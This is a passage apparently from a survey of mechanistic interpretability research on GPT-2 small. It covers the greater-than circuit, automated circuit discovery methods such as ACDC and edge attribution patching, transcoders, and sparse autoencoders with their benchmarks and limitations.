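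However, the idea came from work on models more than fifty times as large, and GPT-2 small served as a check. The check was useful because other people had already worked out which heads did what, so Ahmad and colleagues could not choose components that suited their theory. Gong and colleagues relied on the same findings in July 2026, because they needed a model with documented backups to test whether their method found them before they tried it on eight other models. In both cases the early work on GPT-2 small was still useful, mostly for testing new methods. It is harder to say whether such late results make up for a decline elsewhere.

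*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related behavior in five of the seven model families it examined. In those five, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the running sum, on nearly every token and without any ablation. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't do this. The researchers suggest that dropout may be the reason, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both use it. If so, dropout, which once seemed to explain why GPT-2 small compensates for damage, may instead have prevented a kind of correction that is common in newer models, and nobody could have discovered that correction by studying GPT-2 small alone.

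## The greater-than circuit and automated circuit search

The IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads, but the next well-known circuit in GPT-2 small relies mainly on MLPs. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32.

### Completing a span of years

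The tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so the model only has to predict one two-digit token. Let YY be the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of the ending $y$. Hanna and colleagues measured the probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > \text{YY}} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le \text{YY}} p_y$$

which is 1 if all the probability is on later years. Over 10,000 prompts the model averaged 81.7%. If it put all its probability on two-digit endings, that would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones.

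To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, with a second prompt in which the start year ends in 01. A patched component that normally favors years after 32 favors years after 01 instead, and the model makes more mistakes. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the prediction. An MLP can't access information at other positions, so attention heads have to move the "32" to the end of the sentence, and seven heads in layers 5 to 9 do this. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the main induction heads in the IOI circuit. This makes sense, because the last token, "17", appeared earlier in the sentence, followed by "32".

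The MLPs then turn "32" into a preference for larger numbers. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 works mostly through the other three. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%.

When this circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the prompts were swapped, it was −36.6%.

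No single neuron can compute greater-than, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of scores up or down, while the correct pattern changes shape with the start year. But when Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons, the sum roughly matched the correct pattern.

They couldn't establish how the neurons use the start year. Removing the dimensions of the MLPs' inputs that arrange the years in numerical order made little difference, though that order looks like a natural basis for comparing years. The probability difference was still 64.7% after they erased everything about the start year that a linear method can read from the heads' outputs. The MLPs might contain a memorized list of which numbers follow which.

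They also ran the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a range of prices. On a rising sequence of years it recovered only 67.8%, which increased to 90.3% when they added MLP 7 and two more heads. The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. If the prompt says that a war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in the year "17", the next two digits should be below 32, but the model predicts a larger number. It makes the same mistake with years BC. These errors are good evidence that the circuit is real, since someone who knew only that the model can compare numbers would not have expected them.

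### Removing one edge at a time

Hanna and colleagues had to choose each patching experiment themselves. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work. They treated the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, about 32,000 of them in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm, ACDC, begins with the whole graph and works back from the output:

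1. Take an edge leading into the current component, and replace what it carries with the value from an altered prompt.
2. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's.
3. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every edge into that component, then move to the next component.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, the condition for removal is

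$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the distance so far is 0.050. If removing an edge raises it to 0.052, the edge goes and 0.052 becomes the new starting point. If removing the next edge would raise it to 0.090, that edge stays. Because each removal changes the starting point for the next, the result can depend on the order.

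One run of ACDC on greater-than kept 68 edges. All were in the circuit that people had found, and they covered all five of its component types. A run on IOI took eight minutes on one A100 graphics card, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

The greater-than result is weaker than it sounds, because the run found about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the human circuit. It also used one particular threshold, and the probability difference instead of the KL divergence. To compare methods fairly, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and computed an AUC for agreement with the human circuit. ACDC scored 0.853 with the KL divergence but 0.461, slightly worse than chance, with the probability difference. Someone without the human circuit to check against would not have known which threshold to trust.

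ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When it used the logit difference on IOI, it never found the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, together with many heads that aren't in the published circuit.

### Estimating all the edges at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by extending an idea of Neel Nanda's. They estimated the effect of patching each edge from the slope of the output:

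$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the values the edge carries on the original and altered prompts, and $L$ is the score of interest. Computing the first factor takes two ordinary runs of the model. One backward pass, the calculation used to get gradients in training, gives the second factor for every edge at once, so three passes replace about 32,000. Syed and colleagues called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). On two of three tasks, it matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did.

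However, EAP estimates the effects of patching poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. EAP can still work because it only has to rank the edges, and the ranking can be useful even if the sizes are wrong.

A slope at one point can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a score equals an activation until the activation reaches 2, and stays at 2 after that. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, so patching lowers the score from 2 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP would estimate no effect.

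Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore used a method called EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts. With five steps, the activations in the example would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slopes there are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so the estimate is 0.6 × (0 − 3) = −1.8, close to the true −2. In principle this takes five times as long as EAP, but that is still very little time.

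In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG improved faithfulness on greater-than by about 0.1 for small circuits. The gain was much larger for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. When faithfulness on IOI was measured by logit difference, both methods stopped improving at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching passed 0.8.

*AtP* (2024) identified two causes of missed components and proposed a correction for each. The first is attention so concentrated that its slope is nearly zero, and the second is large positive and negative effects that cancel.

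### Benchmarks for search methods

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, compared these methods on the same data. It measures faithfulness $f$ for circuits $C_k$ that keep different fractions $k$ of the model's edges, and adds up how far they fall from a perfect score of 1:

$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A low score means that a method finds faithful circuits at many sizes, so scoring doesn't require choosing a threshold. The benchmark also includes a model trained to solve IOI with a specified circuit, so researchers can check the edges directly. In the last column below, 1 is a perfect score.

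| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (0 is best) | Model with a known circuit (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Training a mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP already scored so close to the maximum that its successors had almost no room to improve. By this measure, the task is no longer of much use for comparing search methods in that model. EAP-IG's advantage appears in Qwen, a model about four times as large. GPT-2 small also scored 10% or less on each of the benchmark's other tasks, so researchers could not use it to test methods on them.

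Oddly, exact patching did worse than random on the model with a known circuit. The benchmark paper suggests this is because exact patching is so slow that it had to be run on fewer examples. It also points out that testing edges one at a time doesn't show what happens when many are missing together.

Newer work has made the searches more consistent and easier to run, but the gains in accuracy are less clear. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in a competition that used the benchmark. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a variant whose circuits differ less between runs than those from EAP-IG but are not consistently more faithful. The comparison of faithfulness was inconclusive on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. *CircuitKIT*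 (2026), a software toolkit, lets researchers run EAP-IG on six families of models by changing only the model's name.

ACDC can still find smaller circuits than methods that need less compute. In five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC for comparable faithfulness, which leaves people with more edges to interpret.

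### Greater-than through transcoders

Two later studies used transcoders to examine how the MLPs compare the years, a question the 2023 paper had left open. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used them to separate what depends on the prompt from what doesn't. At a single token, an earlier feature $i$ contributes this much to a later feature $j$:

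$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is how active the earlier feature is, $d_i$ is the vector it writes and $e_j$ is the vector the later feature reads. Only $z_i$ changes with the prompt. The product in brackets is fixed after training, so researchers can read general connections from it without collecting examples.

For MLP 10, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance on the greater-than task, while matching that took many more neurons. The most important features each respond to start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow. They give a clearer account of the layer than a sum of ten neurons, none of which makes much sense alone. The account is imperfect, though, because including the 24th feature, which raises the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance.

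In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire then trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with about 590,000 features that can write to their own layer and all later ones. The researchers traced which features influenced the prediction for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then examined the most influential ones across about 100 start years.

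They recovered features that favor larger numbers, as expected, but they also found some that the earlier work had not described:

- One feature is active only for start years from about 06 to 14, and raises endings between 10 and 30. Another responds only to 11.
- One raises even endings after odd start years. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons".
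- One raises multiples of 5, and another tends to raise numbers ending in 2 after start years ending in 1.
- One influential feature does the opposite of the task, raising small numbers and lowering large ones.

The very narrow features look like entries in a memorized list, a possibility the 2023 paper couldn't exclude. If they are, "greater-than" may describe a pattern in the model's answers rather than a single operation inside it. But the evidence is still weak. Goodfire selected the features using one prompt and picked the examples by hand. The researchers measured what each feature adds to the scores but didn't remove any to see whether the prediction changed. Training a transcoder to use few features at a time may also favor narrow ones. And some features behaved differently in the two analyses. The top feature for the ending "18" is most active before the larger years in ordinary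 text, but on the test prompts it mainly favored endings above 60, whatever the start year.

This replication recovered a known result with far less experimental work than the original, and it suggested a new explanation that nobody has yet confirmed.

### Known circuits as answer keys

The tests of ACDC and EAP treated circuits that researchers had found by hand as the correct answer, so a search that found a real connection missing from one of those circuits was scored as making an error. Conmy and colleagues warned that the circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. They also had to fill in some details themselves. For IOI, wherever the published diagram linked two classes of heads, they connected every head in the first class to every head in the second, which gave 1,041 edges. For greater-than, they left out many connections from early layers because these would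 have made up more than half the circuit.

Researchers still test new methods against these published circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its method matches the IOI circuit more closely than earlier methods do, but matches the greater-than circuit less closely than ACDC does. We can't tell from that score alone whether the new method or the published circuit is wrong. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also shows that moderate overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether one can perform the other's task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

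Models built around a known circuit avoid this problem. On 16 of them, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that about three quarters of EAP-IG's errors were missing edges. But a model designed to contain a tidy circuit may be easier to search than one that learned from ordinary text, so good scores there don't guarantee good scores on GPT-2 small. As late as October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested four search methods on one such model together with IOI, greater-than and acronym completion.

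### Finding a circuit and explaining it

Automated search finds the edges in a circuit, but people still have to explain what they do. ACDC can return the path from the heads to the late MLPs, but a person had to work out that the heads carry the start year and that the MLPs make later years more likely. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a search on a 13-billion-parameter model using 32 H100 graphics cards, and notes that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret fully.

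This limits how much time automated search can save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behavior takes 60 days to locate and 40 to explain. If locating it took no time, the work would be 2.5 times as fast, and no better search method could speed it up further. Automated search can also lead to discoveries, as when ACDC helped researchers notice that GPT-2 small uses information at unexpected token positions when it chooses between pronouns such as "he" and "she". But most of the results above concern circuits that people had already found.

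In June 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* still described explaining circuits as largely human work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including IOI and greater-than. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching and other experiments, and wrote a description. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one step, also produced descriptions that agreed fairly well.

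Then the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without having it run any experiments. It listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers. All four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads were right, but it included two heads in the duplicate token class that the Redwood team had not. Claude had never mentioned recognizing the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed that it already knew about the circuit.

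When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results, Claude's performance fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, which would not have happened if Claude had relied only on memory. Less noise made little difference, which could mean that Claude used its memory or that it could still read the results. For other circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

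Some disagreements also arose because the published explanations were inaccurate. One head in Pythia-160m was labeled a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Testing on an unpublished circuit would rule out memorized answers, but there would be no human explanation to compare with. Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't require one. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test can show that two heads do the same thing, but not whether an explanation correctly describes what they do.

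## Sparse autoencoders and their benchmarks

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and MLPs, because these are the components of GPT-2 small's architecture. Many researchers came to suspect that these are the wrong units for explaining what a model does, and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better ones. This work led to new findings about some of the most studied heads in GPT-2 small. SAE scores also rose for several years, but they turned out to be a poor measure of how useful the SAEs were.

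### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls such neurons polysemantic and notes that attention heads have the same problem. In GPT-2 small, head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", but it also helps predict the random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/". Someone who knew only that the head was active couldn't tell which of the two it was doing.

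The usual explanation is superposition. GPT-2 small has many more concepts to represent than the 768 numbers in its running sum, but only a few of those concepts matter at any point in a text. Training can therefore give each concept its own direction in the 768-dimensional space, as long as the directions overlap only slightly. Each of the 768 numbers then helps represent many concepts. If this is right, researchers should study directions instead of neurons, but they don't know in advance which directions the model uses.

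### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small second network that learns candidate directions from the model's activations, without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature values $z$, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

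ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, favors solutions with few active features.

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Here are three ways to represent the activation (1.2, 1.6):

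| Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0, 1.8 | (1.08, 1.44) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Using one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two, as intended. But the solution with the lowest loss has a feature value that is too small, because the penalty pushes every value towards zero.

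Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by removing the penalty and fixing the number of active features:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder in the example compares the activation with each of the three directions, it gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the 2.0, and the reconstruction is exact.

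Large autoencoders also tend to accumulate dead features, which stop responding to any text during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4.

### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a set of 12 autoencoders trained on the model's running sum at different depths. According to their download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each has about 25,000 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. A reader soon found an error in the code meant to revive dead features. Bloom reran the experiments and concluded that the revival code had not worked as intended, but that the autoencoders were still quite good. Anyone can browse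 the features on Neuronpedia, where each has an automatically written label.

Gao and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, along with much larger ones for GPT-4, and looked for measures of quality other than reconstruction. In one test, they removed one feature at a time and counted how many of the next-token scores changed appreciably. Removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for one of the 768 dimensions of the running sum, so the features had more specific effects. They also warned that a feature can look easier to explain than it is. In earlier work on automated labels, the explanation "stop" got a high score for a feature that responded to the word only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" or "can't stop".

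*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes autoencoders for the attention heads in all 12 layers. The researchers trained each one on the outputs of a layer's 12 heads placed side by side, which let them see how much each head contributes to each feature. They judged about 80% of a random sample of features interpretable. They also inspected the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. They confirmed this estimate's claim for head 10.2 without using the autoencoder, by showing that ablating it damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than ablating any other head in its layer.

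The same inspection partly answered the old question of why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Many of the features for head 5.1 responded only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while those for head 5.5 needed just one. The researchers checked this on random tokens. Head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that should come next when the match was one token long, and more than 0.7 when it was longer. Head 5.5 gave about 0.7 even for the one-token match. The researchers also took longer matches from ordinary text and changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

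Their correction to the IOI account, that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and", began in a similar way. They rewrote the output of layer 5 as a sum of features plus the autoencoder's reconstruction error, then removed the features one at a time. Removing any of three features clearly lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated names that had earlier appeared next to "and", which suggested the hypothesis they then tested by patching. In all these cases researchers got an idea from the autoencoder and confirmed it with ordinary experiments, so the findings don't depend on the autoencoder's accuracy.

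### Comparisons with known answers

It is hard to tell whether an SAE has found a model's real features, because nobody has a list of them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore used IOI, for which researchers already knew what information the model needs. They described each prompt by the name to be given (such as "Mary"), the repeated name ("John") and which of the two comes first. For every value $v$ of each attribute, they computed a vector

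$$u_v = (\text{average activation on prompts with value } v) - (\text{average activation on all prompts})$$

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change "Mary" to "Alice" inside the model, the researchers subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Alice". More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer after such an edit as it did when they patched in the real activation from the changed prompt.

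Makelov and colleagues used this dictionary, built with labels, as the standard for two kinds of SAE they trained, one on IOI prompts only and the other on ordinary web text. For each edit, an algorithm chose which features to remove and add, so the features didn't have to match human concepts. With the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, changing up to six features was enough to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the right name. With those trained on web text, edits often required 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and some replaced almost everything the SAE had captured.

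As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues froze the feature directions of some autoencoders at random starting values and trained only the remaining parameters on IOI. These autoencoders did much worse than ordinary ones trained on IOI, but about as well as those trained on web text, which are the kind researchers use to study GPT-2 small as a whole.

Their features were still readable. Many responded to one name or to names in one position, which agrees with the roles the Redwood team had given the heads. The features also suggested new details. In the name movers, for example, the keys mainly contain features for position, while the values mainly contain features for the name itself. This fits a mechanism in which the name movers locate the right name by its position and then copy it.

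Makelov and colleagues also found that the autoencoders systematically missed some features that mattered to the answer, a problem they called occlusion. The query of name mover 10.0 contains both the right name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the autoencoders found a feature for nearly every right name but for at most 22 of the 216 possible repeated names. Larger dictionaries, longer training and more data did not help. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter than those for the right names, and when the researchers shortened the vectors for the right names, more features for repeated names appeared. Squared error gives more weight to longer vectors, even when shorter ones matter just as much to the answer. The autoencoders also made the opposite error, splitting the order of the two names, which has only two possible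 values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning.

The researchers had not tuned these autoencoders extensively, and better ones could have been trained. Most of the web-text autoencoders recovered between 40% and 90% of the model's ordinary performance on text. The test also assumes that the three attributes that humans chose are a fair standard. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that an autoencoder's features could describe the model well in other terms.

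Released autoencoders did not do much better on a different task. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested Bloom's, OpenAI's and two from Apollo Research, whose training also rewarded keeping the model's predictions the same. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knows. If some features carry only the country, patching them from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The score is the average of the accuracy on the two questions. For comparison, they did the same with the individual dimensions of the running sum, which they call neurons, and with directions learned from labeled examples of the task. These are the results for changing the country:

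| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions learned with labels | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo, end-to-end plus later layers | 59 | 44 |

Only OpenAI's autoencoder kept up with the neurons, and the neurons are an even weaker standard than their score of 71 suggests. Patching the whole vector from the other city would almost always make the model give the new country, and the model would still give the old continent whenever both cities were on the same one. The neurons' result in layer 1 looks much like this, since the method patched 89% of them and the model got the country right 96% of the time but the continent only 46%. OpenAI's autoencoder got 95% and 51%. The directions learned with labels scored high, which shows that the two facts can be separated and that the autoencoders missed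 this separation.

Autoencoders with lower reconstruction error did not reliably score better. OpenAI's had the lowest error and the highest score of the four in both layers, but in layer 1 Bloom's scored worst despite having a much lower error than either of Apollo's. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activation in layer 1 with its reconstruction and changed nothing else, the model still answered 95% of the country questions correctly with OpenAI's autoencoder, but only 56% with Bloom's.

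### What goes wrong when the object is "the keys"

In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used Bloom's autoencoder for layer 8 to look for features that predict when GPT-2 small fails at IOI. The model succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts (79.7%). The researchers describe this as within the range reported in *Interpretability in the Wild*, but that paper's figure was 99.3%.

Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring, though the prompts also differ somewhat. In 2022, the Redwood team only compared the probability of the right name with that of the wrong one. The 2026 study let the model write three tokens and required the first word to be the right name. Suppose the right name is "Mary" and the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 5%. The model passes under the 2022 rule but fails under the 2026 rule, even though it hasn't mixed up the names.

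Most of the failures were on prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature that best distinguished failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on the failures. GPT-2 small might be confusing house keys with encryption keys in a way that disrupts the circuit, but these results don't establish that.

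The researchers tested that explanation and it failed. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen when they removed the feature from the running sum, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. They then regenerated the prompts with different random choices. Over five sets, the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts every time, but this feature was the best predictor in only one set. After they excluded the "keys" prompts, the number of features significantly related to failure fell from 146 to five.

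They also trained a classifier to predict failures from either the SAE's 100 best features or, as a simple baseline, the 768 raw numbers of the running sum. The AUC was 0.927 with the features and 0.929 with the raw numbers, so the SAE provided labels that people can read but did not improve the predictions.

The paper doesn't list what the model wrote instead of the right name. Phrases like "the police" or "his brother" are natural after "gave the keys to", so many of these failures may have nothing to do with choosing between two names. They therefore differ from the rarer mistakes that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which the model ranks the wrong name higher, although the object matters in both.

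### How reconstruction can improve without better features

Researchers usually report reconstruction as the share of the model's performance that survives when an autoencoder's output replaces the real activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 3.3, 3.5 and 13.3. Zeros raise the loss by 10 and the reconstruction avoids 9.8 of that, so the score is 98%. Replacing the running sum with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the baseline is instead the average activation, with a loss of 5.3, the same autoencoder scores 90%.

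Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. For GPT-2 small, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports on eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. The share of loss recovered rises steadily with size, to 97% or 98% depending on the baseline, so the score leaves little room to distinguish the better ones.

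Even a perfect score would not guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation with a single active feature, but the features would only list the activations without explaining them.

A more common problem is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with a feature for each concept needs two active features to describe a pig. It can use just one by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig". This makes the description sparser without making it less accurate, so training favors it, but anyone who relied on the "mammal" feature to find mammals would miss the pigs. In practice the exceptions are often arbitrary. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them but not the rest, for no apparent reason.

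In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used eight measures of quality to study such problems in more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They used Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M rather than GPT-2 small. One measure starts with a classifier that should recognize people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers remove the features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions, as it should if gender has its own small set of features.

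The measures often gave conflicting results. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and the automated scores for how easy features are to explain both improved. But in most designs absorption got worse, and removing a fixed number of features corrected the classifier less well. Researchers who looked only at reconstruction would have passed over Matryoshka autoencoders and missed the drawbacks of larger dictionaries.

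The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on the profession test did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly. GPT-2 small is about the same size, so it may be a poor model for comparing autoencoders, and tests on it could miss real improvements in their design.

### Simple methods on practical tasks

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing SAEs on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which just take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights fitted to labeled examples. Probes also need much less compute. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being, an early step in the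 change of strategy that Nanda later described.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and errors in datasets, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer designs had better reconstruction but did not improve as much on the tasks the researchers cared about. They also write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. If this is typical, some of the early enthusiasm about SAEs came from comparing them with weak alternatives, such as single neurons.

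Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether SAEs are useful for other things, and there is a reasonable case that they are. A probe needs labeled examples, so researchers can only train it to detect something they have already thought of. For example, they would have to suspect that it matters whether a name comes before or after "and" before they could train a probe for it, and the Redwood team had guessed instead that the signal was a distance. An SAE may be worth using if it leads researchers to one good hypothesis, even if most of its features are poor. Karvonen and colleagues also admit that their benchmark doesn't directly capture the insights people gain by examining features by hand.

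This defense is hard to test. Someone still has to show that the autoencoder led to ideas that a simpler search would have missed. The "keys" result is a bad example, because counting failures by object would also have revealed it. The different roles of heads 5.1 and 5.5 are a better example. Researchers had known about induction heads in GPT-2 small for years without noticing that these two respond to matches of different lengths, though they had already described induction with longer matches in a small model.

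Few groups are still building new dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia lists five releases for the model between February and July 2024, then none until November 2026, when it added one called ICA Lens and the model's own MLP neurons. Researchers still use the old dictionaries. The 2026 study of IOI failures used one that Bloom had released more than two years earlier, and the whole analysis ran on a laptop.

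## Attempts to explain the whole model

GPT-2 small can continue almost any English text, but researchers have so far described circuits for only a few kinds of sentence. They have no agreed figure for how much of the model's ordinary text prediction they can explain.

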